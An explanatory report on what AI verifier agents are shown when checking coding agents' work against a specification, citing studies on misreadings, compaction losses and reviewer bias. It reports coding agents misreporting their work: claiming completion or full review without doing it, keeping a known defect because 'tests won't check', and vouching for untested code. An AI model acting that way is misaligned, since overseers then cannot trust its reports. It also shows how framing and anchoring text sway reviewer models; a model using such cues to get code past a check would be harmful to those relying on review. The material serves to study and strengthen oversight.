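# What verifier agents are shown when they check generated code against a specification

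## Specifications, coding agents and verifier agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by using tools. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a model in a loop that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and looks things up in documentation until it reaches a goal or meets a stopping condition. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. A verifier agent is a second model session that judges whether the first agent's code does what somebody asked for. How well it can judge this depends a great deal on what it reads, because some errors show up in only some of the material.

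People usually put their requests in writing. The written request is the specification, and it may be a bug report, a page of prose or a numbered list of requirements. The agent that writes code from it is the implementer.

### From the specification to "done"

According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), coding agents usually find the relevant files, read them, edit, run tests and then revise. They repeat and mix these steps as needed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, recorded 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks in real code repositories. The average run had 70 steps and close to 25,000 tokens of written reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one). Less than a fifth of that text contained checkable claims about the task. The rest was about planning edits, navigating the repository and tracking progress. In the last tenth of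 a run, about half of the checkable text concerned what the task required, as the agents compared their work with the request before submitting it.

In the simplest kind of loop, the agent itself decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The developer then gets the changed code and the implementer's summary, a term that covers any prose about the work, such as a completion report, a change description or a commit message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who hand off a task come back to the completion report instead of following each step, and that agents which resume the work later also depend on such records.

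### Why a second agent checks the work

One reason is the volume of code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and calls review a bottleneck. The company was launching a review product at the time, so the figure comes from an interested party.

The other reason predates language models, since standards for critical software have long called for verification by people independent of the development. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, list what one agent does when it works alone: it implements the specification, writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports the change as ready. If the agent misunderstood a requirement, it can write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. Even if it understood everything, it tests only the cases it thought of.

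Some systems use both kinds of check. In *OSFoundry* (2026), which builds operating systems from specifications, an implementation agent compares its code with the specification after every attempt and tries again until the two agree. It then submits the code to a separate review agent.

Using a second agent does not guarantee a better check, though. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, ranks a separate verifier that only rereads the code no higher than an agent that checks its own work by running it or by looking at a screenshot of the result. A separate verifier that also runs the code ranks above both. This is one practitioner's ranking and no experiment supports the order, but it suggests that what the verifier is shown matters, as well as which agent does the checking.

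### Two different questions about correctness

Sion and April use a notation that keeps four things apart:

- **R** is what the stakeholder wants.
- **S** is the specification, the written statement of it.
- **Ŝ** ("S-hat") is the implementer's reading of S.
- **P** is the program.

The implementer reads the specification S, forms an interpretation Ŝ, and builds the program P from Ŝ. If Ŝ equals S, nobody notices that P was built from Ŝ rather than S.

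P ⊨ S means that the program P does what the specification S requires. Whether S captures R, what the stakeholder wanted, is a separate question. Sion and April, following the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson, write this second condition as S ∧ W ⊨ R, where W stands for assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. This means that if the assumptions hold, any program that meets the specification gives the stakeholder what they wanted.

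A program can provably meet its specification without doing what was intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a machine can prove it. The paper's benchmark also includes 182 defective pairings of a plain-English requirement with a formal contract, all of which pass the prover in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets such contracts.

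A verifier that checks P against S cannot fix this because it uses S as its standard. At best, it can notice that S is ambiguous or leaves something out, and ask about it.

### A payment that must happen only once

Two rules for a payment service, adapted from one of the services in Sion and April's study, are enough to make the letters concrete:

> 1. A retried payment never creates a second transaction.
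> 2. The retry key belongs to the user, not to the session.

A retry key, or "idempotency key", is a label the customer's app attaches to a payment so the service can recognise a repeat. For example, a customer pays 40 euros with key k1. The charge goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The app logs the customer in again, which starts a new session, and resends the payment with the same key. A correct program looks up k1 for this user, finds the record of the finished transaction and returns it. If the program instead stores keys by session, it finds no k1 under the new session and charges another 40 euros.

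That second program handles every retry correctly as long as the customer stays logged in, so it will pass a test that pays, retries immediately and counts the transactions.

Here R is something like "customers pay once for each thing they buy". The rules guarantee R only if the app reuses its key on a retry, which is an assumption of type W. S also has a gap, because Sion and April deliberately left open whether an empty key is valid. A program that accepts empty keys and treats them like any other breaks neither rule, but the shop could lose money because a customer who makes two separate purchases with an empty key could pay for only the first.

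### Misreadings and slips

The session-keyed lookup can get into the program through a misreading or a slip. In a misreading, the implementer thought the key belonged to the session and built exactly that, so Ŝ differs from S and P agrees with Ŝ. In a slip, the implementer knew the key belonged to the user but typed the session's identifier instead of the user's, so Ŝ equals S and P agrees with neither. The faulty line may be identical in both cases, but what the implementer writes about it differs, because an honest summary matches the code after a misreading and contradicts it after a slip.

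Researchers make the same distinction under other names. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a codebook that separates "misunderstand", where the work goes in the wrong direction, from "execution error", where the direction is right but the code has a bug. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The agent misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, wrote a faulty implementation in 17.82%, and misreported its own work in 22.58%. An episode can have more than one label.

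Wang and colleagues found that only 5.5% of their agents' claims about the requirements were wrong, against 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaves and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work. This at first seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' result, but Tang and colleagues counted objections, while Wang and colleagues counted single claims. The specifications probably matter as well, because a less detailed S leaves more room for error in Ŝ. SWE-bench Pro spells out the required behaviour in detail. The developers in Tang and colleagues' study often did not, and the study traces 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request.

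About two thirds of the confirmed errors that Wang and colleagues' agents made about requirements were errors of scope, in which the agent understood the requirement but applied it to more or fewer cases than the task intended. The session-keyed lookup fits this pattern because it applies a rule about all retries only to retries within one session.

It is not always clear whether an agent misread a requirement or slipped in implementing it. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) sorted 1,000 unimplemented requirements and found that 32.4% were missing altogether, 21.7% were partly built and 34.1% were implementation errors. It attributes the first two groups to poor comprehension, but some of those requirements may have been understood, since *SWE-Clar* (2026) reports agents that state a requirement correctly and then fail to implement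 it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a choice that meets the requirement, then commit to one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. This is neither a misreading nor a slip in the usual sense, and the agent's reason may appear only in the transcript.

### What a verifier can read

A verifier can receive six kinds of material, alone or in combination. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. The transcript records the messages, tool calls and tool results from the implementer's session.

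| Material | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What P must do | What P does; whether S captures R |
| Implementer's summary | Ŝ, and the work the implementer claims to have done | Whether the claims are true; whether Ŝ equals S |
| Session transcript | Which files the agent opened, what it ran, often why | What P does in cases the agent never examined |
| Code or diff | How P behaves, including on paths that nobody tested | What P ought to do |
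| Implementer's tests | Which cases the implementer thought of, and the results it expected | The cases it missed; whether S supports the expected results |
| Results of running the code | What P did on particular inputs | What it does on other inputs; whether the result was right |

Of the materials a verifier may be shown, the coding agent's summary is the quickest to read and the easiest to get wrong. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In one case, the agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code used a "Load more" button to fetch the next page. Anyone who read the code alongside the report could have caught the error.

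Other false claims cannot be detected from the code alone. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review folders of files and used the recorded tool calls to determine which files each agent had seen. The agent did not access every file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its final response. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes an agent that vouched for a script in its final report, when only the transcript could show that it had never run the finished version.

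Transcripts can also omit some of an agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues studied only open-weight models because commercial ones typically do not expose their full reasoning. In the reasoning they could read, one agent kept a defect in its code on the ground that "tests won't check".

Results from running the code are good evidence if they come from the version being checked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version.

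Working review agents are shown different combinations of material. The agents in Anthropic's *Code Review* read the diff, the surrounding code and guidance files from the repository. By default they look for bugs that would break production, which is narrower than checking whether P satisfies S, since a program that charges by session runs without errors even though it doesn't satisfy S. A reviewer prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* (2026) gives every subagent the title and description of the pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval), usually written by whoever made the change. The smallest fixed setup in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) contains the task's focus, a summary of the key changes, the diff and a little metadata.

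### Counting what a verifier finds

A test needs an input and an oracle, which defines the correct result and is used to judge the output. In the payment example, the oracle might be "exactly one transaction exists". A false oracle rejects correct behaviour because the test's author misread the specification or went beyond it. For example, a test that requires the service to refuse an empty key would have a false oracle, since S does not specify how to handle empty keys.

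A check's detection rate is the share of known errors that it finds. To know which errors are present, researchers commonly insert them on purpose, and these errors are called seeded faults. Sion and April used 46 seeded faults, each a single local edit to a correct program, chosen so that the faulty version passes the tests the implementer can see but fails a hidden set.

Suppose a payment service contains ten seeded faults and no other errors. A verifier reports eight problems. Six each match a different fault and the other two flag correct behaviour as wrong, so the verifier misses four faults.

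- Precision is the share of reports that are right: 6 / 8 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of faults found: 6 / 10 = 60%. This is the same number as the detection rate.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%.

F1 combines precision and recall because either one alone is easy to inflate. A verifier that flags every line would reach full recall but have very low precision. Yang and colleagues' detector of false claims in work reports had a precision of 90.93%, a recall of 86.98% and an F1 of 88.91%.

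An evaluation also needs a rule for when a report matches a fault. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) scores each match on closeness in the file (within five lines), shared keywords and error type, and counts a hit when the score is above a fixed threshold. A different threshold would change all three measures. Matching is simpler with tests, because a test either fails on the faulty program or does not. However, false oracles can inflate detection, since a test that rejects every program would be counted as detecting every fault. Sion and April therefore discard any test that fails on the correct reference program before they compute detection.

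Precision and recall also apply to a single verdict to release or block a whole program. Precision is then the share of blocked programs that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty programs that the verifier blocks. Sion and April could not measure this recall because every program their implementer finally delivered was correct.

A fault seeded into a correct program, such as a session-keyed lookup, does not come from a mistaken Ŝ, so no implementer's summary repeats the mistake. This makes no difference to a verifier that works only from S and the running program, since the second charge of 40 euros appears either way. It may make a large difference to a verifier that also reads the implementer's prose. In that case, the detection rate on seeded faults is weak evidence of how well the verifier catches misreadings, unless the experimenters also wrote a summary that matches the fault.

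## How the implementer's summary takes the place of the specification

To judge the payment service, a verifier needs a statement of what the service should do, because the code shows only what it does. A verifier that receives the implementer's summary but not the two rules has to use the summary as that statement. It then checks whether P satisfies Ŝ, the implementer's reading of the rules, although the shop wanted to know whether P satisfies S. The two checks give the same answer when Ŝ equals S, but they can differ if the implementer misread the rules.

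### A correct check against the wrong standard

In the running example, the implementer interprets the rules to mean that the retry key belongs to the session. It stores keys by session and adds a test that makes a payment, retries it immediately and checks that there is only one transaction. It reports that retries are deduplicated (the service recognises a repeat and does not charge again) and that a key repeated within a session returns the original transaction.

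The verifier opens the code and finds a lookup by session and key, which matches the report. It sends a payment twice and gets one transaction. If it is thorough, it also logs in again, resends the payment and sees a second charge of 40 euros. The report describes deduplication within a session, and logging in again started a new one, so the second charge is consistent with the report. The verifier approves the code, which is the right decision given that the report is its only standard.

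A stronger model would have the same problem. A second shop's specification might really tie the key to the session, and an implementer that read it correctly could produce the same program and report, word for word. A verifier that sees only the program and the report couldn't tell the two shops apart, because only their specifications differ. If it approved both programs, it would miss the first shop's error, and if it rejected both, it would block the second shop's correct program.

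Background knowledge can help a little. A verifier that knows how payment systems usually work may find session-bound keys odd and ask about them. But it would be guessing at R, what the stakeholder wants, and such guesses work best for typical requirements. A vague report can leave more room for guessing than a precise one. If the implementer had written only "retries are deduplicated", the verifier would have had to decide whether a payment resent after a new login counts as a retry, and it might have decided correctly.

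Sion and April argue that a second agent reduces shared errors only if it does not inherit Ŝ, which it could pick up from the implementer's code, rationale or tests. Their paper includes a mock-up of a report that a verifier working from the requirements might produce. In the mock-up, a payment request times out, the client retries, the service stores two transactions, and the verifier recommends blocking the release. A verifier could find this counterexample using only the requirement and a running program, without reading anything the implementer wrote about either.

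Pandey, a practitioner at Salesforce, describes the same failure in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*. In Pandey's hypothetical scenario, an agent misinterprets an ambiguous requirement early on and then builds consistently on the misinterpretation. The tests pass and the reviewer approves the diff, but nothing in the process has checked the interpretation. Pandey says that Salesforce faced the general problem.

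### Summaries of intention and summaries of behaviour

A summary of intention states Ŝ, as in "The retry key belongs to the session, so the service must recognise a repeat within a session." A summary of behaviour describes P, as in "The payment handler looks the key up in the session's table and returns the stored transaction if there is one."

A verifier that checks the code against the implementer's summary of its intentions can find places where the code departs from them. For example, if the implementer reports that the key is tied to the user but the code looks it up by session, a careful verifier can notice the contradiction.

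A verifier that checks code against the implementer's summary can find only places where the summary is inaccurate. An accurate summary matches the code even if the code doesn't do what anybody wanted. Whether the verifier can catch a mistake therefore depends on how the implementer wrote the summary. If it wrote from memory, it probably described the code it meant to write, so the summary doesn't match the code and the verifier can catch the mistake. If it reread the diff first and accurately described what the code does, the summary matches the faulty code and the verifier will miss the mistake by comparing the two.

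Real reports mix the two, in proportions that seem to depend on how the work went. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report in real coding sessions. They reduced each record to a sequence of actions of six types, such as reading, writing and executing. They measured how much of the report's sequence appears in order in the plan, and subtracted how much appears in order in the log. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

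Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median was exactly zero. It was negative in sessions where the agent followed its plan, meaning those reports were closer to the log. The measure rose as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, the reports looked more like the abandoned plan than like the log. A report that a verifier reads as a description of what the agent did may therefore partly describe what it intended to do, especially when the work didn't go as planned. The measure is coarse, since a typical report contains four claims, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that it concerns the order of actions and does not show that reports are wrong about outcomes.

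### An invented example with 100 errors

Suppose a hypothetical set of programs contains 100 errors, 40 of them misreadings of the specification and 60 of them slips. A verifier finds 80% of the departures from whatever standard it receives. The implementer summarizes every program completely and honestly, so each misreading appears in both the summary and the code.

| What the verifier checks the code against | Departures it could find | Found at 80% | Found by a perfect verifier |
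|---|---|---|---|
| The specification S | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| A summary of intention | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| An accurate summary of behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *m* is the share of errors that are misreadings and *d* is the share of departures that the verifier finds, its detection rate is *d* when it checks code against S and *d*(1 − *m*) when it checks against a summary of the implementer's intention. Here the rate with the summary is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A perfect verifier would raise it only to 60%, finding 12 more errors in every 100, while the original verifier would find 32 more if it were given S. A verifier that finds only 60% of departures from S would do as well as a perfect one that works from the summary.

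The example assumes that *d* is the same for both standards, which may be wrong. A summary is shorter than most specifications and uses the same terms as the code, so departures from it may be easier to see. Even if *d* were 95% for the summary, the verifier would find only 57 errors. Real summaries are also incomplete. If they left out the requirements behind half of the slips, only 30 departures would remain, and the verifier would find 24 of them.

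Nobody knows the real value of *m* for code that reaches a verifier. If 60 of the 100 errors were misreadings instead of 40, the ceiling would be 40%.

### How the specification drops out

A verifier can end up without the specification even if no one decided to withhold it. This can happen when the orchestrator, the program or agent that divides the work and passes messages between the other agents, forwards only the implementer's completion report. A newly started agent has only the information in its prompt and the files it can open, so the verifier relies on the report for its account of the task.

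*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured losses at a hand-off of this type. Its orchestrator gives work to a coding agent in two free-text fields, and each call starts a new conversation, although files in the workspace persist. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the name of a required field but never passed it on, which the benchmark counts as a hand-off loss. The true rate may be higher, because the benchmark counts a detail sent only after the agent had written the code as an implementation error. Most losses came from a compliance-review task whose specification had no section on interfaces. On that task, affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. These agents wrote code and did not check it, so the figures show only that orchestrators leave things out, but a verifier called in the same way would depend just as much on the orchestrator's wording.

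The specification can also reach the verifier as an extract or a plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a system in which each agent that carries out a task receives only a task block and a fixed paragraph about scope. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computational simulations, one agent turns a problem specification into a plan and another executes the plan without receiving the specification, so each step has to be self-contained. This design is meant to keep the agents' working context small. An engineer approves both the specification and the plan and may notice a misreading then, but the executing agent has no text that would reveal one. Neither system gives its extract or plan to a code verifier, but a verifier that received the same material would have the same limitation.

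An extract can mislead a verifier even when it is accurate word for word. Suppose the verifier's task includes only the first payment rule, that a retried payment never creates a second transaction. Without the second rule, the verifier isn't told that a retry may come from a new session, and it could reasonably test only retries within one session.

The third way a summary can replace the specification is through compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the software around the model asks for a summary of the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all do this once a session reaches a certain number of tokens. If the specification was a message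 at the start of the session, only what the summary restates is kept, unless the software puts the original back. An implementer can therefore begin with a correct reading of S and lose part of it partway through, and a verifier that starts from the compacted history will be missing the same part.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how well instructions survive compaction on a task in which agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between developers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as statements of what to build. This suggests that the main features in a specification survive compaction fairly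 well. It is less clear whether a qualification such as "to the user, not to the session" would be kept. Salle and colleagues also note that agents can recover much of what they lose by rereading files, so a specification saved on disk is safer than one that exists only in the conversation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They inserted side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, into long sessions, and compaction preserved 17% of them on average. They also examined 126 constraints that people had written into real GitHub issues, which this report counts as specifications, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6%. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open-weight and fairly small, and the one proprietary model preserved between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the type of session. The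 low averages may therefore not apply to the best current agents.

### A reviewer with both texts

A verifier may also have the full specification and work from something shorter. CleverThis' *CleverAgents Implementation Reviewer* is a published prompt for an agent that makes the last check before a piece of work counts as done. The reviewer receives:

- the working directory;
- a description of the subtask;
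- an extract from the specification, called the specification context, with the architectural requirements that apply to the subtask;
- the implementation summary, which is the implementer's own account of its work;
- a summary of the tests;
- a log of earlier attempts;
- the diff, or instructions for producing it.

The prompt also lists the full specification as required reading and describes it as authoritative, so this reviewer does not depend on the implementer's account. However, none of the eight steps in the review procedure includes returning to the full document. The reviewer builds its checklist from the subtask description, reads the specification context for the expected behaviour, and then checks the code and tests against the checklist. If the extract contained only the first payment rule, a reviewer that followed these steps literally could approve the session-keyed lookup,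 unless it had found the second rule in the required reading. The reviewer could not test the payment, because it may read files and view diffs but not run the program.

The procedure does not mention the implementation summary either, so the model has to decide how much weight to give it. CleverThis publishes no figures with the prompt to show which text the reviewer relies on in practice. The next section covers whether a summary can sway a verifier that does read the specification.

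### How often agents' reports are wrong

A verifier cannot rely on agents' reports even to learn what the program does, because the reports are not always accurate. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of the work reports they sampled, more than a third of the total, and 100 of those 162 contained more than one.

They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In 71 cases the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle, as it would if it falsely claimed that every retry in the payment service was safe. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100, and the agent had not traced the request through the program. The collection leaves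 out false claims that users never noticed, and the proportions may differ among those.

Unfaithful claims in an agent's report are hard to find even with good evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the record of the work that preceded each one, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of them, far fewer than their own detector, which uses a list of known types of false claim. A verifier with only the report and the final code would have less evidence, because some claims concern what the agent ran or deployed, which the code may not show.

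An agent's claim of success deserves less trust than its admission of failure. In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. One agent said its work was complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had told it that there were no matching citations. Asking the agent to check again does not reliably fix the problem. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer asked for an item-by-item check of whether a feature worked. The agent confirmed that all ten tasks were in place, but the developer's next attempt to use the feature failed because a database column was missing.

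Reports also leave a great deal out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failures, progress and remaining risks. A model that read the full record of the work answered 92.7% correctly, while one that read only the task instructions and the agent's reports answered 52.0%. The gap was still 34.8 percentage points after fixes that had passed hidden tests. In one case, the agent had realised that changing a password could cause a server error on another device with certain user models, but the reports did not convey this. More often, the reports mentioned the matter but gave too little detail to answer the question. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions when asked directly, so they had information that their reports lacked.

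Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a final report refers to about 9% of the actions in its session, but not every omission matters, since a report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. To focus on the omissions that matter, Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions relevant to supervising the work, and the gap on those questions was 36.1 points.

Studies of pull requests report more favourable results. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a smaller set classified by hand, the most common mismatch was a description of changes that the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents'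 descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found little difference between agents and people. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), but their pull request summaries matched the commits slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88).

The gap between 1.7% and 37.24% comes largely from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues, who reported the higher figure, counted any false or unsupported claim, including claims about tests and deployments that leave no trace in a diff. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score based on the length of the description, the kinds of file it mentions and the type of task. That score found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, and it could not distinguish a user's key from a session's. Measures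 of semantic similarity are not much better suited, since "keys belong to the user" is close in meaning to code that handles keys and sessions. The 37.24% figure is more informative about what a verifier can rely on, though it comes from a single collection of sessions, more than four fifths of which used Claude Code.

Verifiers' reports can also mislead readers. In file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews had a misleading report, depending on the model. Runs that overclaimed were more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent had opened every file.

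An agent can truthfully report that it applied a fix and still leave the requirement unmet. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits web projects against 50 rules for production use, such as keeping passwords out of the source code. When an agent reports that it has applied a fix, the system reruns the check that flagged the problem instead of relying on the report. In a run over 23 sample projects, it received 237 reports of applied fixes and confirmed 212. It rejected the other 25 (10.5%), 21 because the project still broke the rule and four because the fix had broken a different rule.

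The reporter in that run was a stand-in program, not a language model. It applied prepared edits literally and reported that it had done so, so the 10.5% does not measure how often coding agents misreport their work. The run still illustrates a summary of behaviour well. The stand-in had made the edits it reported, so a verifier that compared its reports with the changed files would have had no reason to reject any of them. One file, for example, held four passwords or similar credentials, and each attempt removed only one. Khalid and colleagues also ran ten trials with live agents, using Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, and the agents' reports agreed with the checker every time. Those trials, one or two per rule and all on the same day, are too few to estimate a rate.

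## How a summary sways a verifier that also has the specification

Suppose the shop's verifier now receives both payment rules, along with the diff and the implementer's summary. It no longer has to use the summary as its standard, because it has the second rule, that the retry key belongs to the user. A careful verifier would compare that rule with the lookup by session and reject the program. But the summary can still change what the verifier looks for and how much evidence it requires before it objects.

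### One diff, three descriptions

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested three of these effects on language models that review code. Researchers who study human judgement call them framing, anchoring and the halo effect.

Framing means that people judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them. Anchoring means that the first information people see shifts their later judgements towards it. In a classic experiment that Shahriar and colleagues cite, people who had just seen the random number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations' members, and people who had seen 10 estimated 25%. The halo effect means that a good impression of someone in one respect influences judgements about other things. It is one cause of deference, which here means accepting a claim because of who makes it, or how confidently,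 instead of checking it.

The session-keyed lookup could reach the verifier with any of these descriptions:

- **Framing:** "This stops double charges when a customer taps Pay twice. Please confirm that the second tap returns the original transaction." Nothing here is false, but the request is narrower than the rules. A verifier that does as it is asked will test two taps in one session and never log in again.
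- **Anchoring:** "An earlier review of this change found no defects." The verifier now starts from a verdict. It may notice the lookup by session and find it odd, yet want stronger evidence than usual before it overturns the earlier result.
- **Deference:** "I checked the change against both rules and it satisfies them." A verifier that defers takes this sentence as the result of the comparison it was supposed to make.

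Framing, anchoring and deference can all lead to the same approval, so an experimenter has to vary the text to tell them apart. It is framing if a request to look for double charges changes the verdict on the same facts. With anchoring, the verdict would follow the earlier review's result, and with deference it would depend on who made the claim. Real summaries often combine several of these effects.

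### Cues that shift a security verdict

Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or contained a security vulnerability, keeping the code fixed and changing only the text around it. Their C and C++ set had 435 vulnerable snippets and 435 harmless counterparts, while their 1,242 Java snippets and 970 Python snippets were all vulnerable. They worded each cue in two ways, with a reassuring and an alarming version of each wording, and used a neutral prompt as the baseline.

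For the halo effect, the first wording attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. The second contrasted a long-time contributor known for efficient code with a newcomer whose last contribution was rejected as inefficient. For framing, the first wording mentioned either the benefit of passing safe code or the harm of missing vulnerable code. The second asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations. The anchor was either an earlier automated verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable", or a statement that the code had or had not passed the security checks.

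The table shows the results for C and C++. Each number is the share of vulnerable snippets the model caught with the alarming text minus the share it caught with the reassuring text, in percentage points. A negative number means the model caught more with the reassuring text. An asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Halo, 1st wording | Halo, 2nd | Framing, 1st | Framing, 2nd | Anchoring, 1st | Anchoring, 2nd |
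|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +12.6 | +20.9 | +36.3 | +15.0 | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +45.9 | +35.0 | +29.7 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +17.5 | +19.8 | +22.0 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +11.2 | +25.5 | +30.4 | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 | +29.7 | +26.0 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1* | +21.5 | +11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7* | −0.4* | +13.6 | +16.9 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
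| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +0.0* | +19.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +7.8 |

Framing had the largest effect and was the only cue that moved every model in the expected direction. The average gap across all three language sets, ignoring direction, was 33.2% of the model's neutral detection rate for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect.

Some models responded in the opposite direction. GPT 5.2 caught more vulnerabilities in code attributed to the security engineer than in code attributed to the junior developer. When told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable, its detection rate was about 9 points lower than with the neutral prompt. Mistral 3 went against an explicit earlier verdict but followed the milder statement about security checks. In the table, the author's reputation seems to have almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but under the first wording 12 of its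 verdicts on vulnerable snippets changed in the expected direction and 15 in the opposite one, nearly cancelling out. Nobody could therefore safely predict how a new model will respond to a statement like "an earlier review found no defects".

The cues changed how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable, but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. When a cue raised detection by 10 points, it also raised false alarms by about 10 points. Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine vulnerable snippets that GPT 5.2 had passed as safe but flagged once the code was attributed to the security engineer. The model correctly identified the flaw in only two and was clearly wrong about five.

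Shahriar and colleagues consider whether the models were using the extra text sensibly, since a junior author or an earlier warning might justify a closer look. They argue that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so false alarms should not rise. That argument is inconclusive, because a reviewer who reasonably treated a warning as weak evidence would flag more harmless code as well as more flawed code. The flaws that the models invented are better evidence that they had not looked more closely.

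This study measured the detection of security flaws, and its models had no specification to check the code against. They gave a single response with an explanation of at most ten words, which may have limited their reasoning. The task was also very hard for them. Half of the C and C++ snippets were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the snippets that the models flagged were, which is close to chance. When a model can tell so little from the code, the surrounding text can influence its verdict more.

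In the payment example, the second rule specifies exactly what the verifier should look for, so a cue might matter less. But the halo effect was about twice as large for flaws that a model can find only by reasoning about a program's state (17.0 points on average) as for flaws with a recognisable pattern (8.6 points). The session-keyed lookup is closer to the first kind, since the verifier has to follow a key across two logins.

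Asking models to identify violations raised detection by 16 points over the neutral prompt, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.5. This framing result doesn't carry over directly to summaries, because whoever set up the verifier usually words its task, rather than the implementer. An implementer's summary has this kind of influence only if it contains a request, such as "please confirm that the second tap returns the original transaction", or if the verifier treats the summary's list of features as the list of things to check.

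### Judges that had the task description

An earlier experiment is closer to checking code against a specification, because its judges received a description of what the program should do. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 programming-contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution each. The experimenters removed all the comments from the solutions, then added misleading ones or made other changes that did not affect the program's behaviour.

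Adding the comment "correct code" changed many verdicts. In Python, GPT-4o recognised 63.1% of the incorrect solutions without the comment and 51.0% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 80.7% to 65.3%, and LLaMA 3.1 70B from 83.5% to 58.1%. The judges also accepted more of the correct solutions, so this too was a general shift towards approval. Comments implying that an expert had written the code had much less effect. On the same incorrect solutions, GPT-4o's recognition rate fell by 2.3 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 0.6.

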